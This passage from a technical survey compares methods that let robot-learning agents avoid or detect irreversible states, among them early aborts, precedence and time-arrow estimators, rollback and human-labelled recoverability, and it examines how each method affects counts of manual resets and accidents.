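In the experiments on simulated robots, Q was a discounted sum of rewards rather than a probability. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 at every step and the discount factor was 0.99, so Q-values ranged from 0 to almost 100. The default threshold, Q_min, was 10. In Pusher, where an arm pushes a puck to a goal, the reset reward depended on the puck's distance from its starting place. A puck just out of reach, but near enough to the start to earn 0.5 at every step, would have a discounted total of 50, well above the threshold, even though the arm could never bring it back. Anyone who uses the same threshold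 for another task therefore has to check what Q-value an unrecoverable state would have there.

### Ensembles and the three abort rules

The Q-value is least reliable in states the robot has never visited, where a warning matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of Q-functions, each starting from different random weights. The Q-functions' values should tend to be similar for familiar parts of the table and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

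Suppose five members give a proposed push the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.7, and Q_min is 0.4.

| Rule | When it aborts | Value compared with 0.4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | All values are below Q_min | 0.7 (highest) | Continue |
| Realist | The mean is below Q_min | 0.35 (mean) | Abort |
| Pessimistic | Any value is below Q_min | 0.1 (lowest) | Abort |

Ensemble size affects how strict the two extreme rules are. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly scoring a safe push below the threshold, a pessimistic ensemble of 5 would block that push 41 per cent of the time, and one of 20 would block it 88 per cent of the time. Real members share their training data, so their errors overlap and the effect should be smaller.

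Eysenbach and colleagues expected the optimistic rule to explore better but need more manual resets. In a small grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In the simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to resets or final reward. The number of networks mattered more. On Pusher, an agent with a single Q-function failed to learn and still needed many manual resets, while enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 members slightly reduced resets without affecting reward. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from less biased predictions in new states rather than from the particular rule.

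### What N failed resets prove

The agent can't test every possible policy before it requests a manual reset, so it treats a state as irreversible once the reset policy has failed N times. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for irreversibility. If the mug is on the floor, every attempt to return it will fail, however large N is. But all N attempts can also fail when the mug is in a far corner and a better policy would retrieve it.

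Suppose the reset policy succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts when success is possible, and failures are independent. A thousand recoverable situations then produce about 200 unnecessary requests for help with N = 1, but only one or two with N = 4. However, with N = 4 a stuck robot has to fail four times before it requests help, and on hardware each attempt also takes robot time and human attention and causes wear, as Telrandhe and Sharma note. If failures are not independent, because the policy makes the same mistake in the same corner every time, a larger N only postpones the unnecessary request.

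Raising N can therefore lower the count of manual resets in two ways. It removes false alarms, which is a real improvement, but it also keeps the robot stuck for longer after each fall, leaving less time for it to fall again.

*When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (Zhang and Weihs, 2023) uses the term "near-irreversible" for states that are difficult but not impossible to leave. Whether a state is near-irreversible depends on the current policy, so the same position of the mug might cause a manual reset in the first hour of training and none in the tenth. When requests for manual resets fall during training, the robot arm may be dropping fewer mugs or getting better at retrieving them from awkward places, and the count doesn't show which.

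Zhang and Weihs replace the failed-reset test with a measure of how varied recent states have been. The program divides the run since the last reset into blocks of at least a chosen length and requests a reset when enough of them show too little variety. In a simulated pick-and-place task, this method needed far fewer resets than a fixed schedule. It also learned at least as quickly as a forward and reset pair that received perfect information about a hand-made list of irreversible states. Such a list can include an apple on the floor and still miss one wedged behind a bowl. The variety measure can also miss irreversible states, because an arm swinging over an empty table produces very varied joint angles. For the mug task, the measure would have to depend mostly on the mug's position.

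The count also depends on which starting states are acceptable. In the simulated robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues accepted any state with a reset reward above 0.7. If a stuck state scores 0.75, the reset is treated as successful and the agent never requests intervention, so the count omits its entry into that state.

Two details of the rule could also make replications disagree. The paper's text counts a reset as successful if the policy visited an acceptable state at any time, while its pseudocode checks only the final state. If an arm slides the mug through its starting place and on towards the edge, the reset succeeds according to the text but fails according to the pseudocode. The pseudocode also doesn't clear old failures after a manual reset. If followed literally with N = 4, it would require another manual reset after a single new failure.

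### Evidence from the grid world

The clearest evidence for early aborts comes from a grid world with several absorbing cells, which the agent can enter but not leave. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. These are medians over 10 runs. Q_min is a threshold on a probability, which can't be lower than 0, so setting it to 0 in effect turns early aborts off. The experiment therefore compares the same agent with and without early aborts.

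Most aborts happened next to the starting cell, where the forward policy kept proposing moves into a neighbouring absorbing cell. The number of aborts can overstate the number of falls prevented, because the forward policy can propose the same bad move repeatedly and some of the blocked moves may have been harmless. Only a comparison between thresholds shows how many manual resets the aborts prevented.

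A second grid had two goals, one of which was absorbing. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but the reset policy kept the agent out of the absorbing one. The success rate would be the same for either goal, although an agent that chose the absorbing one would need a manual reset after every success.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Eysenbach and colleagues also used five simulated robot tasks. In Pusher, the arm could knock the puck out of its workspace, and in Cliff Cheetah and Cliff Walker, a running or walking body could fall off a cliff. These accidents didn't end the episode, so the agent stayed stuck until it requested a manual reset. The other two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, were fully reversible.

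Leave No Trace mainly compares its method with ordinary training, which had a manual reset after every episode. On Pusher, the method learned somewhat more slowly but eventually reached the same reward with half the manual resets. On Cliff Cheetah, it used an order of magnitude fewer manual resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. The researchers suggest that early aborts helped the cheetah learn by saving exploration time that the ordinary agent spent stuck until the next reset.

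These figures are better evidence of saved labour than of avoided accidents, because ordinary training used scheduled resets while Leave No Trace requested its own. A reset policy that put the puck back after half the episodes would halve the reset count without preventing any accidents.

Changing the threshold within Leave No Trace is a better test. In both tasks, lower thresholds led to more manual resets. Raising the threshold, Q_min, to 80 on Pusher gave nearly the same reward with 33 per cent fewer manual resets. Part of that reduction could still have come from keeping the puck close to the start, where even a mediocre reset policy succeeds. The paper reports only manual resets, but a simulator could easily have logged how often the puck left the workspace, which would have resolved this question.

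For Cliff Cheetah, the paper states that a threshold of 10 prevented 69 per cent of the "early aborts" that ordinary training would have performed. This must be a mistake for "manual resets", because ordinary training has no reset policy and so can't perform early aborts, and the experiment was designed to test whether early aborts prevent manual resets. A 69 per cent reduction in manual resets is smaller than the order-of-magnitude saving in the main comparison, which would be about 90 per cent. The difference may be because the main comparison allowed two reset attempts before a manual reset, whereas the default was one.

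The number of attempts had a large effect on manual resets. On Pusher, one attempt (N = 1) led to 64 per cent fewer resets than ordinary training. Four attempts reduced the remainder by a factor of 2.5, to about 14 for every 100 in ordinary training, and lowered the reward by less than 25 per cent. On Cliff Cheetah, more attempts brought the count close to zero with no change in reward. Even the one-attempt reduction on Pusher was larger than the reduction in the main comparison, where two attempts only halved the resets. This may be because the main comparison counts resets up to the point of equal reward, which Leave No Trace reached later, while the comparison of attempt numbers covers a fixed amount of training.

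Each of these experiments used five random seeds, giving five runs that differed only in their random choices. The reported figures are medians over the runs that solved the task. In most experiments all five did, but where a run failed, the median excludes its resets, however many there were.

### What the reset policy adds when nothing can go wrong

In the ball task, Eysenbach and colleagues compared Leave No Trace with an agent that had only a forward policy, both without manual resets. Once the forward-only agent had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it got no more practice at catching. It failed in tests that started with the ball hanging below the cup. Leave No Trace took the ball out again after each attempt and learned to catch it. Both agents had a reset count of zero, so the difference between them showed only in the tests.

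For peg insertion, the researchers swapped the roles, so the forward policy pulled the peg out and the reset policy put it back in. Each run began with the peg in the hole. Early aborts stopped the removal whenever the peg was about to go further than the insertion policy could handle, so the insertion policy practised from very close at first and then from gradually further away. It learned the task, and the number of manual resets levelled off after about a million steps. An agent that practised only insertion, with a manual removal after every episode, never improved. Because early aborts also changed what the agent practised, a difference in final reward can be due to that as much as to any accidents they prevented.

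### Limits of the method

All of this evidence comes from simulation, where a program can read the exact state and measure its distance from the start. On a real table, the agent has to judge from camera images whether the mug is back in its starting state. If a chipped mug looks the same as a whole one in those images, the agent will treat the chipped mug as restored.

The agent also can't recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. A mug therefore usually has to fall before the agent can learn to prevent it. That may be acceptable for a mug, but the method can't be the only protection against an accident that must not happen even once.

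The method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although the paper notes that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of the workspace. An agent that broke five glasses would have half the reset count of one that pushed ten blocks out of the workspace. The paper suggests giving each kind of reset its own penalty but does not test this.

The request rule also did poorly in a later comparison by Xie and colleagues, where Leave No Trace needed significantly more resets than their own method, PAINT, on their mug and peg tasks.

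### Switching when the agent is confident

*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), by Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, also uses a learned estimate to decide when to switch between a forward and a reset policy, but for nearly the opposite reason. Their method, RISC, estimates how likely the active policy is to reach its current goal, and is more likely to switch when that estimate is higher. If the arm has pushed the mug to within a few centimetres of the coaster and almost always succeeds from there, it has little to learn by finishing. Turning back early leaves more time to practise on parts of the table where it still fails.

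Leave No Trace interrupts the forward policy when it seems unlikely to be able to return to the start, while RISC interrupts it when success seems likely. These rules can conflict near the edge of the table. RISC would let an arm that rarely succeeds there keep practising, which could increase the number of falls. The RISC paper acknowledges that the method may not suit environments with irreversible states. If RISC needs few manual resets on a task where nothing can fall, this is therefore not evidence that it would need few on an open table.

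When a switch interrupts the forward policy, many algorithms treat this as the end of the episode and give everything after it a value of zero. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* shows that it is crucial to bootstrap at the last state instead, counting the estimated value of continuing from there. This kept the learning targets consistent and greatly improved performance.

In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) argue that this goes too far when recovery takes time. They trained a real one-tenth-scale car on an enclosed track. After a collision, a fixed controller took over and drove the car clear of the wall. If G is the reward the car can expect after recovery and τ is the number of steps that recovery takes, the delay should reduce the expected reward, measured from the moment of the crash, by (1 − γ^τ)G. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of three seconds at 20 steps a second,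 that is 45 per cent of G. Treating the crash as the end of the episode subtracts all of G, while RISC's treatment subtracts almost nothing for recovery. Honda and colleagues used the actual delay, and their car learned to drive faster than cars trained with existing methods.

The choice should also affect how often the trained policy crashes, because an agent has little incentive to avoid the wall if recovery carries no penalty. This difference would appear in a log of switches to the reset controller but not in the count of manual resets, since the car recovers by itself.

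### Learned resets for large pretrained models

The newest test of learned resets gave much less favourable results. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used vision-language-action models, which are large networks, pretrained on demonstrations, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, a robot arm had to put objects on plates and other receptacles. Each task lasted 80 steps, and a scheduled reset came only every 2,560 steps, or once every 32 tasks. Between resets the objects drifted apart and eventually left the arm's reach, after which the model learned nothing from the remaining tasks.

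One version of the training added a learned reset in the style of Leave No Trace. The model alternated between the task and an instruction to put the object back on the table. The model did no better than with scheduled resets alone. Wu and colleagues say this is because the reset was as hard to learn as the original task, and because the arm could still knock objects out of reach while practising the reset.

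Their description of this version mentions no check on the forward policy's actions, so the result is evidence against learned resets without early aborts, but it doesn't test the aborts themselves. Adding aborts would take some work because the researchers trained the models with PPO, which estimates the value of states but not of individual actions, so there is no ready-made Q_reset(s, a) to compare with a threshold.

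A scripted check between tasks did help. It reset the scene whenever an object had fallen or was out of reach. With SpatialVLA, one of the two models, this raised the success rate from 14 to 64 per cent. The check can trigger extra resets, so Wu and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal budget of 1,000 resets, and the scripted check still did better. Resets helped more when they came soon after an object was lost. But the script read the objects' exact positions from the simulator, and a real robot would need to detect the loss from its camera.

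## Predicting irreversibility from the order in which states occur

A robot can learn to recognise many of these losses from its own recordings, without a script or human labels. In a log of the mug arm's training, images of the mug on the table come before images of it on the floor, and come after them only if someone has reset the scene. Grinsztajn and colleagues, who defined the degree of reversibility φ as a return probability, built a method on the idea that if one state always comes after another, the step between them is probably irreversible.

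### Learning which state came first

The method trains a neural network to put pairs of states in order:

1. The program picks two states at random from the same run, no more than w steps apart.
2. It shuffles the pair, so that their position gives nothing away.
3. The network outputs the probability that the first state of the shuffled pair came earlier in the run.
4. The program checks this against the recorded times and adjusts the network to make the correct order more probable.
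5. After training, a step from s to s′ counts as irreversible if the network's probability that s comes first is above a chosen threshold.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. In every recording, a dropped glass is whole at table height before it is in pieces on the floor, so the network can order the two states with near certainty. The ball bounces back up, so the high position comes after the low one about as often as before it, and the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for either order.

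The window w excludes pairs of states far apart in time, which tend to be either trivial or impossible to order. Like a small K in φ_K, a small window makes slow returns look irreversible, because the training pairs then include the mug leaving its place but never its return. Ferret gives an example from the puzzle game Sokoban in which undoing a single push takes at least 17 actions.

### What a low score guarantees

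Write ψ(s, s′) for the precedence of two states, the probability that s′ comes after s when both occur in the same run. The empirical reversibility of action a in state s is then

φ̄(s, a) = E[ ψ(s′, s) ],

where the average is over the states s′ that the action may lead to. It measures how often the old state comes after the new one. The score is 0 for the glass and about 0.5 for the ball.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

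φ̄(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2,

where φ_π(s, a) is the probability that the policy π, which produced the recordings, returns to s after taking a. The factor of one half comes from the first visit to s, which always precedes s′. If the arm pushes the mug from s to s′ and brings it back once, the order is s, s′, s. The old state comes after the new one in one pair out of two, so the run contributes 0.5. A run in which the mug never comes back contributes 0. If the arm brings the mug back in 10 per cent of runs, the average is 0.05. Read in the other direction, the theorem means that an action with a score of 0.05 has a return probability of at most 0.1.

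A high score guarantees much less, because precedence is calculated only from runs in which both states occur. Suppose the mug starts near the edge, and in 99 runs out of 100 the arm knocks it off at once. In the remaining run, the arm slides the mug to the centre, pushes it back to the edge, and then knocks it off. Only this run contains both positions. The edge comes once before the centre and once after it, so the push from centre to edge scores 0.5, although the chance of getting the mug back to the centre afterwards is about 1 in 100.

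The theorem also concerns exact probabilities over very long runs, which the network only approximates from pairs of states inside the window. With continuous joint angles, the arm never returns to exactly the same state, so the network's estimates depend on which states it treats as alike.

### Habits that look irreversible

Because φ_π depends on the policy that produced the data, it can be far below φ. If an arm always slides the mug to the coaster and then waits for a reset, the data never show it sliding the mug back, so the score for its pushes is 0 even though φ is 1.

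Grinsztajn and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the policy is random enough to take every action in every state with probability at least ρ. If an action can be undone with certainty within K steps, its score is then at least ρ^K / 2. A reversible action therefore never scores exactly 0, and unlimited data would distinguish it from an irreversible one. But the difference can be tiny. With ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum score is 0.0005 for K = 3 and 0.00000000005 for K = 10, which is too small for any trained network to distinguish from 0.

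This makes precedence awkward for counting over a long training run. Policies usually become less random as they improve, so an estimator that keeps learning from the latest data could flag more and more pushes as irreversible while the table, the mug and the arm stay the same. The count would go up because the policy had improved. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, raise the same objection and add that a nearly deterministic policy can cause errors in both directions. They also object to using one threshold for every state.

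Resets can cause the opposite error. If the recording continues through a manual reset, the mug is on the floor in one image and back on the table in a later one, and the network learns that falls are reversible. Every reset, including those that a simulator performs automatically, therefore has to begin a new run in the log.

A test that doesn't use order avoids some of these problems. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict which action would lead from s′ back to s, and another to predict the state that action would lead to. If that predicted state is close enough to s, the step counts as reversible. The arm doesn't need to have made the return movement, but the networks need data about movements in both directions, which Jiang and colleagues get by training on pairs of tasks,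 such as opening and closing a door.

Their test is strict because, like the Khepera experiments of 2007, it allows only one reverse action. An arm that pushes a door shut without holding the handle can't pull it open again by reversing the movement, so the step fails the test, even though the arm could grasp the handle and open the door. Most pushes of a mug would fail too. Wrongly rejecting a step does little harm in their work, because they use reversible steps as extra training data and lose only a little of it. But a count of irreversible transitions based on this test would include nearly every push.

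### Penalising irreversible steps or rejecting them

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes a step that the network classes as irreversible. The agent can still take such steps if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) filters the policy's actions before they reach the robot. It rejects any action whose score φ̄(s, a) is below a threshold β, and the policy draws again until an action passes.

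RAE compares the two states after the step. RAC evaluates an action before it is taken, when s′ is not yet known, so it needs a second network trained to predict the score from s and a alone. Leave No Trace also checks actions in advance, but it switches to a reset policy when an action fails the check. RAC has no reset policy and looks for a safer action in the same state, which helps only if one exists.

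The theorem implies that an action scoring below 0.4 has a return probability below 0.8 under the policy that produced the data, so a filter with β = 0.4 may reject actions that the arm could usually undo. Perfectly reversible actions often score only about 0.5, so a threshold much above that would leave the policy with hardly any actions.

### Cartpole, Turf and Sokoban

In Cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the task's reward and trained an agent with only the RAE penalty, and it still learned to balance the pole. The penalty was enough because failing at Cartpole is nearly the same as doing something irreversible. A balanced pole sways both ways, so its states occur in either order, while a pole that has tipped too far only tips further. A robot arm trained on a mug task with only this penalty could avoid it by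 never touching the mug.

Cartpole+ is the same task with a limit of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 200. Ferret reports that a random policy, with RAC as a filter and β = 0.4, reached the full 50,000. Two standard learning agents, DQN and M-DQN, typically scored less than 3,000. Since the random policy has no skill, its score is due entirely to the filter. Scores rose steeply as β went from 0.1 to 0.4, so the result also depended on choosing the right threshold.

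Ferret concludes that RAC can guarantee safe behaviour from the very first step. That is true only if the estimator is already good at that step, which requires learning from earlier runs. If poles fell in those runs, the count should include those falls, but a count of zero that starts with the filter's first use leaves them out.

Turf is a small grid world for testing side effects. The agent has to reach a goal, either by a roundabout path or by a direct route across grass. The grass turns brown permanently wherever the agent steps on it, but the task doesn't penalize this. An ordinary PPO agent tended to cross the grass. With RAE, the trained agent kept to the path. With RAC and a threshold of 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass even during training.

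An agent that tramples the grass and one that walks around it can both reach the goal every time, so their success rates would be identical. The number of manual resets wouldn't distinguish them either, because an agent can continue after trampling the grass. Only a count of irreversible transitions shows the damage, and here the agent can keep that count without being told that grass matters. It would avoid leaving footprints in sand just as carefully if they were permanent.

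Sokoban is a harder test. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible. The researchers compared IMPALA, a standard large-scale learning algorithm, with and without RAE on 1,000 levels. With RAE, the agent got stuck less often, scored higher and solved nearly all the levels.

Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels need at least one irreversible action, for example because a target is next to a wall. RAE allows such pushes when they lead to enough reward, but a perfect RAC filter would make those levels impossible to solve. A count of irreversible actions is also of limited use for judging an agent in Sokoban, because a flawless solution may contain several. The number of levels in which the agent gets stuck is more useful.

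Because few actions are irreversible, using the classifier to count them can greatly overstate the total. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It then flags 95 irreversible actions and 495 of the 9,900 reversible ones, giving a count of 590, almost six times the true number. These errors matter less when training an agent with RAE, because an occasional undeserved penalty only makes it a little too cautious. For measurement, someone has to check a sample of the flags by hand and correct the total. Human labels can also replace the order of states altogether, as in PAINT, the method of Xie and colleagues.

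### A potential that rises with time

The earlier *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to give each state a single number h(s), called its potential, rather than to compare pairs of states. Training maximizes the average of h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) over the recorded steps, plus a term that stops h from growing without limit. Moving around reversibly should leave h unchanged on average, while breaking something should raise it.

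For a finite set of states, they solve the problem exactly. If the limiting term penalises large values of h, the solution is

h(s) = [ p_N(s) − p_0(s) ] / λ,

where p_0(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, p_N(s) is the probability of being in s after N steps, and λ is the strength of the limit. The potential is therefore high wherever the policy tends to end up. Suppose every run starts with the mug on the left. After N steps the mug is on the coaster in 60 per cent of runs and on the floor in 1 per cent. The coaster then has 60 times the potential of the floor, although the arm could slide the mug back from the coaster and could never fetch it from the floor.

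Rahaman and colleagues also use a second kind of limit, which penalises the square of each change in h. With two states, the difference in potential is then (2f − 1) / 2λ, where f is the share of crossings between them that go forwards. The difference is 0 if crossings are equally common in both directions, and largest if they only go forwards, however rare the crossings are. This solves the problem with rare falls, and f carries much the same information as precedence. The penalty doesn't help with an arm that never happens to slide the mug back.

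The policy can even reverse the arrow. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of Kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of someone practicing it, broken vases come before whole ones, so whole vases would get the higher potential. Averaging over all possible policies would solve this but is not feasible, so they instead use recordings of a policy that acts at random. Random actions are unlikely to repair a vase, but they are also unlikely to get very far, so the potential may be unreliable in parts of the environment that only a skilled agent reaches.

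The vase experiment used a 7 by 7 grid world in which a vase vanished whenever the agent entered its square. The potential stayed level while the agent moved around and rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase. Breaking a hundred vases raises the potential about a hundred times as much as breaking one. Precedence doesn't capture this difference, because a classifier gives about the same probability that one broken vase comes after none as that a hundred do. The potential therefore comes close to counting irreversible transitions automatically. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a penalty proportional to the rise in potential, whereas RAE's penalty is the same for every irreversible step.

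In Sokoban, too, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. It sometimes fell again when the agent moved the box away, as a measure of reversibility should.

In other experiments, the jumps for broken vases remained clear when the researchers added random noise to the state. But the measure went wrong when they added a clock, because the potential then rose with the clock at every step, whatever the agent did. On a real robot, a draining battery or a warming motor could have the same effect. Precedence ought to be at least as vulnerable, because a network that receives the time can put any two images in order without using information about the mug.

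The potential also depends on friction. In Mountain-Car, a car in a valley has to get up a hill. With friction, the potential was highest for a car standing still at the bottom, which is where cars driven at random come to rest. Without friction, it was nearly constant and therefore uninformative. But a car at the bottom can still drive out, which is the goal of the task. The high potential marked a state that random driving tends not to leave, so a log that treated that state as unrecoverable would be wrong.

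A recent experiment casts some doubt on whether modelling the direction of time helps with a related problem, detecting faults such as corrupted sensor readings and failing motors. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one, and raised an alarm when the difference between the two likelihoods was unusual. This method did very well against 14 other detectors across six simulated environments. However, the forward network alone was about as accurate on their main measure, better on another and quicker to raise the alarm, so they recommend using it without the backward network.

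The result is a reason to test any order-based estimator against a plain detector of unfamiliar steps trained on the same data, although detecting faults is not the same as detecting irreversible steps. An irreversible step can be predictable, as when a mug falls off a table. Mittag and colleagues also found that when the test compared the later part of a run with the earlier part, 8 of the 15 detectors reported anomalies in runs that had none, because their scores drifted over time. They avoided this by comparing each score with one from a normal run at the same time step. The same comparison should show whether a potential is tracking elapsed time.

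### Rollback, and the resets it hides

Precedence and the potential both help an agent avoid irreversible steps, but neither can undo one. Sorstkins and colleagues add an undo operation called rollback. They use Q-learning in small grid worlds, with a table that holds one Q-value for each pair of state and action.

A second table, Φ(s, a), replaces the precedence network. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the program adds the pair to a waiting list with a deadline K steps later. If the agent is back in s before the deadline, the result is y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. The table entry then moves slightly towards the result:

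Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + α y.

With enough visits, Φ(s, a) approaches the probability that the current policy returns to s within K steps. This measure is more direct than precedence and needs no adjustment for a factor of one half, but it only works if the agent visits exactly the same states repeatedly. It also depends on the agent's behavior as much as precedence does. The program subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, so actions that the agent rarely undoes earn less reward.

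Rollback happens after the action. The program adds the reward to the value of the new state, and if the total is far enough below the previously estimated Q-value, it lowers the Q-value and returns the agent to the previous state. The agent therefore does step off the cliff before the simulator undoes the step.

The first test was CliffWalking, a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one side. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, after which the simulator puts it back at the start. The second was Taxi, in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. It loses 1 point for every step and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and it gains 20 for a delivery. Each agent had 100,000 episodes. The average CliffWalking episode took 181 steps, while the shortest route takes 13, so every episode seems to have begun with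 an untrained agent.

With the full method, falls dropped by 99.8 per cent and the average score in CliffWalking rose from −400 to −180. In Taxi, illegal actions dropped by 99.9 per cent and the score rose from −1,653 to −567. The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately. The averages per episode were:

| Agent | Falls in CliffWalking | Rollbacks in CliffWalking | Illegal actions in Taxi | Rollbacks in Taxi |
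|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.209 | None | 110.2 | None |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | None | 111.8 | None |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 110.3 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 111.5 |

Sorstkins and colleagues conclude that rollback accounts for most of the method's benefit. Rollback alone scored slightly better than the full method in both tasks, while the reversibility penalty alone scored slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning. The experiments may not have tested the penalty fairly, though, because the learning rate α was only 0.01. At that rate, even 100 successful returns in a row would raise a table entry only from 0.1 to 0.67. If the table started afresh in every episode, most entries can hardly have changed, so the penalty was almost the same for every action.

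The table also suggests that agents with rollback alone made mistakes about as often as ordinary agents. They needed 2.4 rollbacks per episode where ordinary agents fell 2.2 times, and 110.3 where ordinary agents made 110.2 illegal moves. Their mistakes were not counted because the simulator had undone them.

The scores support this. In Taxi, the full method's steps, illegal actions and deliveries should add up to about −679, but the reported average is −567. The difference of 111.5 points is exactly the average number of rollbacks, so a step that the simulator took back must have carried no penalty, although the paper describes rollbacks as counting towards the reward like other steps. If every rolled-back action in Taxi was illegal and had received the usual 10-point penalty, the agent with rollback alone would have scored −1,655, practically the same as ordinary Q-learning. In CliffWalking,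 deducting 100 points for each rollback gives about −415, compared with −400 for ordinary Q-learning.

In Taxi, an illegal pick-up or drop-off leaves the taxi and the passenger where they were, so the rollback cancels a penalty but has no state to restore. In CliffWalking, the simulator does move the agent. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a way to restore the previous state, such as a checkpoint, and that this can be hard to provide in a real system.

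A rollback returns the agent to its previous state rather than a starting state, so it isn't strictly a reset, but it is outside help that serves the same purpose. Ordinary CliffWalking also includes such help, because the simulator returns the agent to the start after every fall. Rollbacks and returns to the start together came to 2.2 per episode for the ordinary agent and 3.4 for the full method. The full method had 99.8 per cent fewer falls than the ordinary agent but 56 per cent more interventions.

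The automatic return to the start can also distort the Φ table. If the agent falls from the square diagonally above the start, the simulator puts it back at the start, and it can walk to the square it fell from in two steps. With K = 2, the value used in these experiments, the fall then counts as reversible, and the agent avoids part of the penalty.

For the mug arm, a rollback would mean that someone picks the mug up off the floor and puts it back exactly where it stood just before the push, near the edge. This takes more work than returning it to its usual starting place, and the next push could knock it off again. A log should therefore list every rollback as an intervention, unless the arm brought the mug back by itself.

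## Learning from human labels and deciding when to ask for help

Precedence, potentials and reset-policy values all depend on how the robot behaves, but a person can usually tell from one picture whether the mug is out of reach. In PAINT (proactive agent interventions), Xie and colleagues therefore ask people to label states as 1 if recoverable and 0 if not. The agent uses these labels to learn to avoid unrecoverable states and to train a classifier that determines when to call for help.

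### The value of being stuck

PAINT gives the agent the usual reward when an action leads to a recoverable state and R_min − ε when it leads to an unrecoverable one, where R_min is the lowest possible reward in the task and ε is a small extra penalty. Without help, the agent would receive R_min − ε at every later step as well, for a discounted total of (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ). With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that total is −10.

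Since this total never changes, the agent doesn't have to learn it from experience on the floor. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards a target called the Bellman backup, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. PAINT uses

target = R(s′) × [ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − R(s′)) × (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R(s′) is the label of the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. With a label of 1, this is the ordinary target. With a label of 0, the target is −10 at once, however little the agent knows about mugs on floors.

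In a deterministic world, any action that keeps the scene recoverable then has a value at least ε higher than any action that doesn't, whatever policy the agent follows. This is because the agent receives at least R_min for the first kind of action and, at worst, the penalty on every step after that.

The guarantee is much narrower when outcomes are random. It compares actions that keep the scene recoverable with probability at least η₁ with actions that do so with probability at most η₂, and it requires η₁ > η₂ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the second kind of action must have less than a 1 per cent chance of leaving the mug on the table. A nudge that knocks the mug off the table three times in ten falls outside the guarantee, although the penalty would still lower its value.

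The experiments set ε to 0 in two of the four tasks, which removes the guaranteed gap. For the other two, the paper's appendix gives ε = −0.1. This presumably means a reward of −0.1, because a negative ε would make a fallen mug more rewarding than one standing idle on the table.

### Finding the boundary by binary search

A person doesn't have to label all 25,000 states after every fall, because a run between two resets has at most one boundary, with recoverable states before it and unrecoverable states after it. If the arm has some chance of getting back to the start from its state at step 900, it also has some chance from its state at step 899, because it could take the same action again and continue from there. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so a recoverable state can't come after an unrecoverable one.

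The person can find the boundary by repeated halving. In a 25,000-step recording, they first look at step 12,500. If the arm could still retrieve the mug then, any loss came later; otherwise, it came earlier. There are 25,001 possible answers, including no loss, and each label rules out about half of those remaining, so fifteen labels are enough (2¹⁵ = 32,768). Eighty trials of this length need about 1,200 labels, close to the 1,021 that Xie and colleagues report for their tabletop task.

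The argument relies on the paper's definition, which labels a state 1 if there is any nonzero chance of recovery. Suppose the mug hangs half over the edge at step 10,000 and the arm accidentally knocks it back onto the table at step 10,050. Someone who labels states by whether the arm would probably save the mug might label the first state 0 and the second 1. The labels then switch more than once, and binary search can find the wrong switch. Under the paper's definition, the hanging mug gets a 1 because the arm did save it.

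Software agents based on language models leave logs with a similar structure. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves that every failed run of a web-browsing agent has a first fatal step, provided that the task was solvable at the start, the website responds deterministically and the agent has a limited number of steps. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions could still finish the task in the remaining steps, so an otherwise harmless detour can be fatal if it uses up the last spare step.

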